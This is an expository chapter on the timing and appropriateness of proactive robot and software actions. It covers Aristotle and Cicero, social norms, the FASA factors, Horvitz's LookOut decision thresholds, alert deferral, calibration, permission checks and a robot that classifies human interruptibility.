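# Timing and appropriateness of autonomous robot actions in social settings

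## What it means for a robot to act at the right time

Robots and software agents increasingly start tasks without waiting for a command, in places where people eat, sleep, work and talk. A robot can do a useful task well and still annoy or harm the people around it, because it acted at a bad moment or because nobody wanted a robot to do that task. Such an act lacks appropriateness, which is how well an action fits the people, place, relationships and moment, in the judgment of those it affects.

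A robot vacuum cleaner might clean the living room on Monday while everyone is out, run the same program on Tuesday during a family dinner, and run it again on Wednesday while a baby sleeps in the room. The carpet would end up equally clean each day, but the household would be annoyed on Tuesday and Wednesday.

People can judge separately whether vacuuming is a good thing to do, whether now is the time, and whether this robot should do it. *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (Ajaykumar and Huang, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people aged 67 to 94 where they lived. One woman of 74, who already owned a robot vacuum, did not want a machine deciding when to start, because she has to clear things out of its way first. She also did not want it running while the kids were there, because it could bump into them. She would allow an exception if it sensed that they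 had tracked in a lot of dirt. Her objections were about timing, but two other participants had objections that better timing would not resolve. A man of 75 refused robot help with feeding his dog at any hour, because feeding is when he and the dog socialise, and another woman did not want a robot to help her bathe, because her husband used to do that. Eleven interviews cannot show how common such views are, but they do show that some people object to when a robot does a task and others to a robot doing it at all.

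People can welcome a robot's help with a task and still find its timing a problem. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers put a mobile robot in ten homes for four days to remind people of family routines. Families welcomed the reminders, and parents especially liked handing some of them over to the robot. But in interviews, the same families described tensions over when the robot spoke and over its authority in the household.

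### Right timing in Aristotle and Cicero

Aristotle made right timing part of virtue in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 350 BC. In Book II, chapter 6, he argues that people can feel fear, anger or pity too much or too little, and that virtue lies in feeling them at the right time, about things and towards people that warrant them, for a good reason and in a fitting way. He then says that actions, too, can be excessive, deficient or intermediate.

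For Aristotle, the intermediate depends on the person, so it cannot be found simply by averaging. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two too little, the trainer should not necessarily order six, which may be too little for Milo the wrestler and too much for a beginner. By the same reasoning, vacuuming at half power throughout dinner is not obviously a sensible compromise between vacuuming and waiting. In chapter 2, Aristotle says that particular cases fall under no art or precept, so agents must consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. If he is right, good timing will be hard to program in advance.

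Aristotle also holds that some acts are wrong whenever and however they are done. He remarks that nobody commits adultery well by choosing "the right woman, at the right time, and in the right way". Similarly, it would be wrong at any hour for a robot vacuum to secretly send video of the household to strangers.

In chapter 4 he says that a virtuous act also needs an agent who knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. These conditions transfer badly to machines, but it seems possible to apply his test of the act without his test of the agent. His comparison with grammar is still useful. Someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, and a vacuum on a timer can likewise happen to start when the room is empty, then start during dinner the next week.

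In *De Officiis*, a work on moral duty written in 44 BC, Cicero treats timing as a matter of manners as well as virtue. Drawing on the Stoics, he describes orderly conduct as "the science of doing the right thing at the right time" (Walter Miller's 1913 translation). In his main example, the poet Sophocles and Pericles, then fellow commanders, were meeting on official business when a handsome boy passed. Sophocles remarked on the boy's looks, and Pericles told him that a general should control his eyes as well as his hands. Cicero adds that Sophocles would have deserved no reproach for saying the same thing at a trial of athletes. Many modern readers would object to the remark in either place, since standards of conduct change. Cicero's other example is closer to the case of a robot vacuum. A man who silently rehearses a court case on a walk does nothing wrong, but people will think him ill-bred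 if he does it at a dinner.

A robot's words and movements can each be right and still convey the wrong thing if they come in the wrong order. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, a 2026 paper on lessons from human-robot interaction, points out that a robot should begin its reassuring words before it turns away to end an encounter, unless the designer coordinates the two as one gesture. Mistakes like this resemble the small faults that worried Cicero, which most people miss, like a harp slightly out of tune. He was less concerned with gross breaches, such as singing in the streets, which he thought hardly needed teaching.

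### Norms, context and proactive action

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a kind of situation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) ties norms to "sanctions", meaning expressions of approval or disapproval. On this account, a behaviour is normative when a community's conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as a house rule against vacuuming after nine. Others are implicit, meaning that people recognise violations but could not write down one agreed rule. The norm for how close a running vacuum may come to someone's feet is probably implicit.

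*NormAct* (2026) tests whether AI systems that plan a robot's actions meet expectations that people rarely spell out. Each scenario gives the system a first-person view and an ordinary goal that doesn't mention the relevant norm. The eleven task types include waiting in a queue, not interrupting, and staying out of private rooms.

Context means the facts about people, place, task and moment that change whether an action is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues sort these facts into the situation, people's identities and roles, and culture. They also distinguish strangers from intimates. Strangers follow general norms that no individual can change alone. Families and friends adjust to their own history, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. A household robot therefore works where general norms give the least guidance, since some families, for example, may not mind a robot vacuuming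 during dinner.

Older evidence indicates that whether a behaviour is appropriate depends partly on how it fits the situation, not only on how strict the situation is. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, 52 undergraduates judged 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. Some behaviours rated higher than others overall, and some situations permitted more than others, but the particular pairing of behaviour and situation also accounted for a substantial part of the variation. A designer therefore cannot decide whether a robot should vacuum during dinner just by adding a score for vacuuming to a score for dinner. The students were rating conduct in general, not robots, but the pairing probably matters for robots too.

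A proactive action is one the system starts without a request. Someone who presses the start button on a robot vacuum has already decided that it is a good time to clean, but a vacuum that starts because its camera has detected crumbs has to make that judgement itself. A timer falls between the two, since a person chose the hour but not the circumstances at that hour.

A request alone doesn't make it the right time for a robot to act, because the action usually affects other people too. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* describes a robot that was asked to fetch coffee and went along a corridor that a cleaner had just mopped. It left tracks, and the cleaner was unhappy.

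### Five factors, applied to the vacuum

The FASA (factors of social appropriateness) model came out of a German research project on artificial assistants. It lists five factors that shape whether people find an act appropriate: the type of action or task, the situational context, the characteristics of the individuals, the relations between those interacting, and standards of customary practice.

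For the vacuum, the type of action is a noisy chore that involves moving around and can nearly always wait an hour. The model also counts omissions as actions, so leaving broken glass on the floor until after dinner would need to be justified too. The situational context changes from an empty room on Monday to a family meal on Tuesday. Position matters as well as timing. In *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), people who rated pictures of household scenes did not consider vacuuming very close to a person appropriate.

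Individual specifics include the sleeping baby and, more generally, how receptive a person is to interruption at that moment, which researchers call interruptibility. One of the women Ajaykumar and Huang interviewed wanted a robot to work only when she told it to, because at other times she might be out or asleep in her chair.

Relations between the people present matter because a robot vacuum may disturb someone other than its owner. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) raises the case of people who share the space but don't own the robot, and who may never have agreed to have it around them. A dinner guest, for example, can hardly be expected to reprogram the host's vacuum, and it is unclear whether the robot should operate as if the guest had consented.

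Customs range from one family's habits to the norms of a whole society, and when these conflict, somebody has to decide whose norms to follow. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests AI models in everyday household situations and gives each model the rules of a particular house. For 11 episodes, it also includes versions with the rules reversed, to check whether models follow the rules they are given or default to what households usually do. In some cases, models adjusted to the reversed rules.

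FASA is a checklist, not a procedure. It assigns no weights, its factors overlap, and its developers say that the list may be incomplete and that one factor can decide a case alone. Time is included under both the type of action and the situational context instead of being a separate factor, on the grounds that a particular hour matters only for what it indicates about something else. That seems right for the vacuum, since seven o'clock is a bad time because people are eating.

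The model's more practical contribution is to distinguish observables from indicators. An observable is anything a sensor can pick up, such as the volume of voices. It becomes an indicator once a person or program interprets it as evidence about the situation. Loud voices might indicate a party, a quarrel or a television.

Leibo and colleagues argue that one part of this interpretation has become much easier for current systems. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. A language model can already identify a phone as something that probably belongs to somebody, and a designer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Detecting the relevant evidence remains a problem. The coffee robot had no detector for freshly washed floors, so information about them never reached any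 part of the system that could have used it. Its developers considered using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge whether a route was socially appropriate at that moment, but they did not build this.

### False alarms and misses

*This robot vacuum cleaner comes with dual RGB cameras* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Narwal's Freo 20, a robot vacuum launched in August 2026, switches to a low-noise mode when it recognises cribs and baby toys. A crib is a reasonable indicator of a sleeping baby, but cribs are empty for much of the day, and babies also fall asleep in other places, such as car seats.

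A robot can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it acts when it should have held back, as when a robot vacuum runs loudly past a baby in a car seat because there is no crib in view. In a miss, it holds back when it should have acted, as when the vacuum cleans cautiously around an empty crib although the family wanted a thorough clean. Both terms describe the robot's action, not the detector's output, so a detector that reacts to an empty crib causes a miss.

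Suppose the vacuum combines everything it senses into one score, which tends to be higher when cleaning would be welcome, and starts whenever the score exceeds a cutoff *c*. Good moments sometimes score low, because someone left the television on. Bad moments sometimes score high, because the baby is very quiet. For simplicity, let the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for bad moments and on *d* for good ones. Then

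$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(c), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(c-d)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Raising *c* lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The distance *d* measures how well the sensing separates good moments from bad. With some invented values:

| Sensing | Cutoff *c* | False alarms, as a share of bad moments | Misses, as a share of good moments |
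|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| *d* = 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| *d* = 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| *d* = 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

With *d* fixed at 2, a more cautious cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. Better sensing, shown in the last row, reduces both. A vacuum can also reduce both without better sensing if it starts using information it already has but doesn't use, such as the time.

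These rates can make a system look better than it is. If cleaning would be welcome at only 10 of every 100 checks, the middle setting produces about 8 well-timed runs and 14 badly timed ones. Most of the vacuum's runs would interrupt the family, even though its decisions are correct at 84% of checks.

The cutoff depends on how bad each error is, and waking a baby is usually worse than leaving crumbs. Expected utility makes this comparison exact by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. But holding back can also be the wrong choice. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a very small pilot survey in which eight people ranked four behaviours for a delivery robot that meets someone at a lift. When the robot carried urgent mail, they preferred it to explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry, rather than simply act or wait, and they ranked standing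 there and doing nothing as the least appropriate option. When the mail was not urgent, they wanted the robot to give way.

The nine cases below run from a 1999 email assistant to robotaxis at emergency scenes in 2026. In each, we can examine both how the system chose when to act and how people responded. The harms range from a moment's irritation to interference with an emergency crew.

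## LookOut: a rule for acting, asking or waiting

LookOut was an experimental add-on for Microsoft Outlook that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments, sometimes before they asked. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to work out when software should act without being asked. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Researchers were debating whether to build agents that act for people or better tools for people to operate themselves, and Horvitz wanted to combine the two.

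Microsoft had already released a proactive helper, the Office Assistant, with Office '97 in January 1997. *The Lumiere Project*, a 1998 paper by Horvitz and four colleagues, describes that assistant as a derivative of their research on inferring what software users need. In *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture, Mutlu says LookOut never became a product but sees the same pattern in Gmail's event detection and in Google Calendar. Mutlu also uses the shorter names act, ask and wait for the responses that Horvitz calls action, dialog and inaction.

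### From an email to a probability

When someone opens a message, LookOut runs a text classifier on its header, subject and body to estimate the probability *p* that this person will want to look at the calendar or schedule something. Horvitz's team trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to scheduling and half not. Depending on *p*, LookOut does nothing, asks the person, or acts without asking.

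If LookOut goes ahead, a second stage searches the text for a date and time. It works out relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. LookOut then opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, which the person can correct and save.

An offer made as soon as a message opens comes too early, because the user hasn't read the message yet. The team recorded how long people spent on messages before opening the calendar by hand. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages, and LookOut uses the curve to set the delay before its offer. It can also fit a timing model to one person's habits.

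### The threshold for acting

There are four possible outcomes, since the person either wants to schedule something or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1. The values below are invented.

| | The person wants to schedule (goal) | The person does not (no goal) |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0.5 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The expected utilities of the two choices are

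$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, no goal})$$

$$EU(\text{no act}) = p\,u(\text{no act, goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{no act, no goal})$$

At the threshold probability *p\**, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

$$p^*\,[u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{no act, goal})] = (1-p^*)\,[u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})]$$

The left side is what acting gains if the person wanted it, and the right side is what acting loses if the person didn't, each weighted by its probability. Solving for *p\** gives

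$$p^* = \frac{u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})}{[u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})] + [u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{no act, goal})]}$$

With the values in the table, *p\** is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40. Suppose a colleague writes "Lunch on Thursday?" and the classifier outputs a *p* of 0.8. Acting is worth 0.90 and doing nothing 0.50, so LookOut should act. For a newsletter that happens to mention a date, with *p* at 0.1, acting is worth 0.55 and doing nothing 0.85, so LookOut should do nothing.

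The formula depends only on how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the person doesn't have the goal (a false alarm, here 0.4), and how much worse doing nothing is than acting when they do (a miss, here 0.6). A threshold of 0.9 therefore amounts to treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. The formula assumes that both differences are positive.

The threshold depends on the situation. If the person is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window might be worth only 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises *p\** to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. An email with *p* at 0.5 would then open the calendar when the person is less busy, but not during concentrated work. Horvitz also considers a person in a hurry, for whom missing a chance to help is worse. If the value of doing nothing when help is wanted falls from 0.4 to 0.1, with the other original values unchanged, *p\** drops to 0.31.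 For someone both absorbed and in a hurry, *p\** is 0.47, close to the original threshold.

### Asking first

A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what they wanted. Suppose that, with the original utilities, asking is worth 0.85 if the person wants to schedule and 0.8 if not. The expected utility of asking is then 0.8 + 0.05*p*.

| *p* | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
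|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.50 | Act |

Waiting and asking are equally good where 0.9 − 0.5*p* = 0.8 + 0.05*p*, which gives *p* = 0.18. Asking and acting are equally good where 0.8 + 0.05*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.67. So LookOut should wait when *p* is below 0.18, ask when it is between 0.18 and 0.67, and act when it is above 0.67. Asking helps most at *p* = 0.40, where acting and waiting are equally good.

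But questions interrupt people too. For the absorbed person, suppose an unwanted action is worth 0.1 and an unwanted question 0.5. The range for asking then shrinks to 0.47–0.73. If an unwanted question is worth less than 0.3, asking is never the best choice, and LookOut again has a single threshold, at 0.57.

### Making wrong guesses cheap

Even with good utilities, LookOut will sometimes guess wrong, so Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. In one mode, an animated character asks its question aloud. Horvitz wanted it to have the manners of an "intuitive, courteous butler". The person can say "no", "not now" or "go away", or just close the message, and the character nods and disappears. If nobody answers, it waits, makes an apologetic gesture and withdraws. It waits longer when *p* is higher, or when it picks up sounds like "hmmm" that suggest the person is thinking.

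Easy dismissal raises the utility of an unwanted action, which lowers *p\**. An icon that stays on the screen lets users click on it when LookOut has failed to help them, which raises the utility of doing nothing and therefore raises *p\**.

LookOut also does less when it is unsure. If it cannot find a specific date and time, it shows the relevant week and leaves the rest to the person. *p* is only the probability that someone wants to schedule, so it doesn't account for LookOut getting the date wrong. Suppose half its dates are wrong, and a wrong date is worth 0.6 to someone who wanted an appointment. Then *u*(act, goal) is 0.8, and *p\** rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Showing the whole week avoids some of the loss from wrong dates.

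Horvitz lists twelve principles in all, and Mutlu groups them under four questions for designers:

| Question | Horvitz's principles, shortened |
|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Automate only where it adds real value; weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty |
| Do I know enough? | Allow for uncertainty about the person's goals; ask when the answer matters; do less when unsure |
| Is the timing right? | Consider the person's attention; keep wrong guesses cheap; behave in socially appropriate ways |
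| Can the user stay in control? | Make the service easy to start and stop; let people refine its results; remember recent interactions; keep learning |

Mutlu advises designers to have a system act only if all four answers are yes. This rule is stricter than Horvitz's calculation, in which a large enough benefit can outweigh bad timing. For example, a smoke alarm should go off during dinner because the warning matters more than the interruption.

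What a system should do after silence also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In one of Mutlu's examples, an Apple Watch asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are OK, and calls emergency services after 60 seconds without an answer. LookOut withdraws when nobody answers. Both can be right, because silence from someone reading email probably means they are busy, while silence after a fall makes an injury more likely. Mutlu describes the watch's threshold for calling as high, but Horvitz's formula seems to imply a low one. If missing a real injury is 99 times as bad as an embarrassing false alarm, the threshold *p\** is 1%.

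### Deferring an alert

Waiting rarely rules out acting later. If LookOut can make the same offer in ten minutes, staying silent now does less harm, so the threshold for acting now should be higher. For example, if the value of doing nothing when help is wanted is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the threshold *p\** rises from 0.40 to 0.57.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, presented in July 1999, made time an explicit part of the calculation. Their Priorities system handled alerts about new email. It was meant to interrupt only when the cost of delay exceeded the cost of interrupting now. In simplified form, it should alert the person when

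$$r \times m > c$$

where *r* is the expected loss for each minute of delay, *m* is the expected number of minutes until the person would see the message anyway, and *c* is the expected cost of interrupting now. A classifier estimates how urgent the message is, which determines *r*. For *c*, a more advanced version used a model of the person's attention that drew on calendar entries, sounds in the room, and keyboard and mouse activity.

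Suppose someone writing a report will next check email in 30 minutes, and an interruption now would cost them the equivalent of $2. A message about a competitive bid loses 10 cents of value a minute, so an immediate alert is worth $3 and should go through. For a routine message that loses 1 cent a minute, an immediate alert is worth only 30 cents, so it should wait, perhaps until the person stops for a chat and an interruption costs 20 cents. Horvitz and colleagues also let the system bundle messages. An immediate alert covering eight routine messages is worth $2.40, which justifies one interruption if the longer alert costs less than that.

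The evidence for Priorities shows how well it estimated urgency, but not whether its alerts made people better off. One of the researchers rated 200 of their own messages for urgency. These ratings correlated strongly with the system's estimates (0.9), but they all came from one person who had helped design the system.

A simpler policy, bounded deferral, holds an alert until the person is free or a time limit runs out. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined three working days of logs from 113 Microsoft employees, who had defined "busy" for themselves. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average. For two other employees, the researchers calculated that a four-minute limit would have reduced the number of alerts during busy periods over a week from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to 0 for the other.

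Those are large reductions for a short wait, but nobody tried the policy live in this study. The definitions of "busy" also drew on computer activity and nearby conversation, so a 43-second busy spell may often be a burst of typing rather than a whole task. An alert that arrives in the pause afterwards could still break someone's train of thought.

### Who sets the utilities?

LookOut comes with default utilities. People can replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen this way still implies some set of utilities. For example, the system in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) triggers a language-model assistant whenever a score reaches 0.5. If that score is a true probability, the threshold implies that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

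Designers who choose the defaults may choose badly, or in their own interest. A company that wants people to use a feature has a reason to treat unwanted offers as nearly harmless. The alternative is to ask users. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible had people state how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each situation, and report that people were comfortable doing so. This puts one person's interruptions on a common scale. It works less well for comparing different people's interruptions, because a dollar means more to a cleaner than to a senior manager, so a shared robot that added up their bids would favour the manager.

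Inferring utilities from behaviour has problems too. In a field study by Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), only about a quarter of email notifications led people to switch to their email at once. Although participants knew that notifications distracted them, they said they highly valued the awareness they provided, so a designer who counted clicks might mistake the other three quarters for false alarms. When participants turned notifications off, some checked email more often and others less, so a single default would probably suit only some of them.

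The best reply to this objection is that a system without explicit utilities still involves a value judgment. Any system that sometimes acts unprompted trades false alarms against misses, and that tradeoff is easier to inspect and change when it is written down. I think this reply is convincing for LookOut, where the person who sets the utilities also bears most of the consequences.

The rule is less convincing for a machine that several people live with. In *Vision*, a paper on home assistants, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) suggest representing each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that one member of a household wants the vacuum to run now and a 0.1 probability that another does. Averaging gives 0.5, which looks like uncertainty, but the household needs a rule or a compromise because more data about either person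 would not settle the disagreement.

### When the probability is wrong

The rule also needs *p* to be well calibrated. If LookOut outputs 0.7 for a hundred messages, about seventy of the recipients should want to schedule something. LookOut's classifier is a support vector machine, which normally produces a score rather than a probability. In Priorities, Horvitz and colleagues used John Platt's technique of fitting a curve to convert such scores into probabilities.

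A converted score can still be wrong if the training messages differ from real ones. Half of LookOut's initial training messages were about scheduling. If only a tenth of a user's actual email is, a classifier calibrated on the training mix would overstate the odds that a message is about scheduling ninefold. A message it scored at 0.67, the border between asking and acting, would really have a probability of 0.18, the border between asking and waiting. LookOut would then open the calendar for some messages that barely justified asking the user.

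In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant with a version of Horvitz's threshold in which the cost of a miss counts for less when the person probably doesn't need help. They scored it by F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards making welcome offers and avoiding unwelcome ones. With uncalibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7, one calculated from costs alone scored 46.8, and one that also took account of need scored 70.3. Both calculated thresholds did worse than the fixed one because the probabilities they relied on were unreliable.

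The researchers then trained the model to estimate need and acceptance explicitly, and F1 rose to 85.1. A final calibration step raised it to 86.6 and cut the share of offers that were unwanted from 25.2% to 22.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training rather than calibration. The test used recorded events, so nobody was interrupted. Three language models voted on whether help was welcome, and their votes agreed with human annotators 89% of the time.

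Designers can reply that calibration can be measured and that a system can keep correcting itself. LookOut does this by saving each message as relevant or irrelevant, depending on whether the person soon opens the calendar. This also reveals some misses, which many systems never detect. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents* that an agent that stays silent usually gets no evidence about whether help was needed. If its *p* is too low in some situation, it may stay silent there indefinitely.

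A model trained on one person may not work for another. Horvitz and Apacible built models to predict how disruptive an interruption would be, using five hours of office recordings from each of two people. The models were right 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level. When the researchers swapped the models, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than guessing that way. Even the 73% and 64% are probably too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and divided them at random between training and testing, so many test slices came right next to training slices.

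The same value of *p* can also rest on different amounts of evidence. A home assistant might output 0.6 because someone accepted its help on 60 of 100 similar evenings, or because it has never seen this person before and 60% of other households accept. An and colleagues argue that it should behave differently in each case, perhaps taking a reversible action for the familiar person and asking the new one about their preferences. Horvitz's rule uses only *p*, but a designer can account for this difference within the rule by adding the benefit to later decisions to the utility of asking. That benefit is larger for the new person because the assistant would learn little from asking the familiar one again.

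### Whether permission fits on the scale

Horvitz's *p* is the probability that someone has a goal, but people can have a goal without permitting a machine to pursue it. The man who refused robot help with feeding his dog still wanted the dog fed. A system that estimated only whether he had that goal would put *p* near 1 and act every time.

A designer could fix this case by assigning a low utility to the robot feeding the dog, even when the dog is hungry. But this treats the man's refusal as one more factor to weigh, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Many people don't think of rights this way. If someone has told an assistant not to read their private messages, it should not read them just because it has found an unusually good reason to.

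Tang and colleagues' framework checks permission before it calculates utility. It keeps a record of what the person has authorised, which only verified consent or withdrawal can change, so the agent cannot infer permission from someone having accepted its help last week. The agent rules out any action outside the record, however useful it seems, and any action too likely to cause severe harm. It then picks the best remaining action, which may be to ask for permission.

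This seems the best reply, since it keeps Horvitz's rule for ordinary trade-offs and stops that rule from overriding a refusal. But somebody still has to decide how much risk of severe harm is too much, so that part of the limit is a value judgment expressed as a number. A permission check also cannot settle conflicts between duties, as when a patient's right to refuse medicine conflicts with a duty to protect her health. Asking does not help when the person cannot answer. Someone unconscious after a fall cannot authorise a call for help, so a watch that makes such calls needs permission in advance.

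## A laboratory robot that judges whether a person can be interrupted

Horvitz's rule needs a figure for the harm an unwanted interruption does, and researchers have measured this mostly with people at computers. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers, reading a passage and filling in a form. Everyone also received the same side tasks, such as choosing a headline for a news story, but half received them in the middle of a main task and half between main tasks. People interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks, made twice as many errors, reported 31% to 106% more annoyance and had twice the increase in anxiety. The main tasks lasted about 30 seconds, so a system could have avoided much of this harm by waiting a few seconds.

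Interruptions can increase stress even when they don't make people slower or less accurate. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to answer batches of emails, sometimes without interruption and sometimes while a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people took about 23 minutes when uninterrupted and 20 to 21 minutes when interrupted, with no more errors. But when interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter messages and reported more stress (about 9 on a 20-point scale, against 7), frustration and effort. The researchers think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

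Breaks are usually thought to be better moments to interrupt because mental workload drops briefly between finishing one task and starting the next. According to *Counting the Wait* (2026), research shows that interruptions at natural task boundaries reliably disrupt people less. But the benefit doesn't always appear in performance. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey predicted the best moments to interrupt using breakpoints that viewers had marked in videos of a task. Interrupting at those moments reduced annoyance and frustration but had no effect on how well people resumed the task.

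Some pauses in a task are also worse times to interrupt than others, so a robot that treated every pause as an opportunity would sometimes choose a bad one. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) tested students on six quick sorting steps in a fixed order, which they seemed to group mentally into two sets of three. After an interruption of 2 or 4 seconds, the next step took 1.86 seconds instead of 1.31, and students picked the wrong step 7.3% of the time instead of 1.5%. The delay was longest just before the third step, at 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.52 before the fourth step, where the new set began, and 0.49 before the second step.

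The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a model by Iqbal and Bailey that used the structure of a task to predict how disruptive an interruption would be, with 56–77% accuracy. A robot that comes across somebody at a workbench usually doesn't know the task's structure and has to rely on what it can see and hear.

### A scale of interruptibility

Banerjee, Silva and Chernova (2018), in *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects*, describe what they present as the first mobile robot system that judges interruptibility as it goes along and uses the result to time its approach. They proposed this scale:

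| Label | The person's state |
|---|---|
| INT-4 | Not busy, and aware of the robot |
| INT-3 | Not busy, but unaware of the robot |
| INT-2 | Busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary |
| INT-1 | Very busy, and the robot should not interrupt |
| INT-0 | Unknown, because the robot cannot sense enough |

INT-0 gives the robot a reason to move to a better viewpoint or try someone else instead of guessing. INT-3 covers people who show no interest in the robot but would not mind it coming over, such as somebody gazing out of a window. Earlier robots that looked for signs that a person wanted to interact would not have approached them.

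Banerjee and colleagues distinguish interruptibility from the decision to interrupt, which also depends on factors such as the urgency of the robot's errand. For Horvitz's threshold, the scale helps to estimate the harm of an unwanted interruption, but not the harm of failing to make a needed one. The wording of the scale blurs this distinction, since INT-1 rules out an interruption regardless of urgency.

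The robot uses a person's state and context to estimate whether they can be interrupted. The person's state includes where they are, which way their body and head are turned, whether they are looking at the robot, and where sound is coming from. For context, the researchers used nearby objects, since someone in a lounge with a coffee mug is probably easier to interrupt than someone in the same chair with a laptop.

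To compare ways of combining these cues, the researchers recorded small groups acting out everyday scenes in a common area. They cut the recordings into 1,516 quarter-second segments, labelled each on the scale, and joined them into sequences of one to two seconds. They then scored eight types of model on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.94 using only position and gaze. Adding some cues made other models worse because the sensors were unreliable. For example, estimates of which way a body faced were sometimes wrong by 90 degrees or more.

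Object labels improved several models or left them unchanged. But people had supplied the labels by hand, and the researchers then corrupted about 10% of them to imitate a real detector. They advised designers that reliable object detection can make up for poor tracking of people.

### Why the robot follows a sequence

The random forest judges each moment by itself. For the robot, the researchers instead chose a latent-dynamic conditional random field (LDCRF), which labels a whole sequence of readings together. It assigns each label its own set of hidden states, which are patterns that the model picks up in training. If *X* is the sequence of sensor readings, *Y* a sequence of labels and *H* a sequence of hidden states, then

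$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{H:\,h_i \in \mathcal{H}_{y_i}} P(H \mid X)$$

The sum covers every sequence of hidden states in which each state *h<sub>i</sub>* belongs to the set for the label *y<sub>i</sub>* at that step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a single step "busy" has one state that resembles reaching for a block, with probability 0.30, and another that resembles reading instructions, with probability 0.25. "Interruptible" has two states, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.10. The most likely single state belongs to "interruptible", but the model chooses "busy" because its states add up to 0.55, compared with 0.45 for "interruptible". The model also learns how likely each state is to follow another, so one odd reading is less likely to change the label.

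Stability matters because the robot approached only after five consecutive "interruptible" labels, which took 2.5 seconds at two readings a second. If a model is right about a free person 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. A label that keeps changing would therefore delay the robot's approach even when the person is free.

In tests on recordings from 15 sessions of the later experiment, the LDCRF, the random forest and a neural network did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often their output changed. On the robot, however, the random forest and the neural network kept switching labels after tiny changes in the scene. The researchers therefore chose the LDCRF, and they say that nobody has properly studied why the tests on recordings did not predict this behavior.

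The LDCRF also had trouble in live use. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same robot, gives the model an F1 of 0.79 out of 1 in pilot sessions, down from near-perfect results on the original recordings. Its output flickered too, because people moved and worked in more varied ways than in the recordings. Adding the positions of people's joints raised F1 to 0.87 and steadied the output. By then the model had only two labels, busy and interruptible, and its training data came from the same room and tasks as the experiment.

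### The assembly experiment

The researchers analysed sessions with 42 people aged 21 to 29, who built structures from wooden pieces in a mock factory. Between builds, experimenters used invented excuses, such as a broken tablet, to create two breaks of about six minutes, and invited people to sit on a couch. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own builds. Each time, it stopped at an observation point, then drove up to the person and made its request. If nobody picked up its tablet within two minutes, it left.

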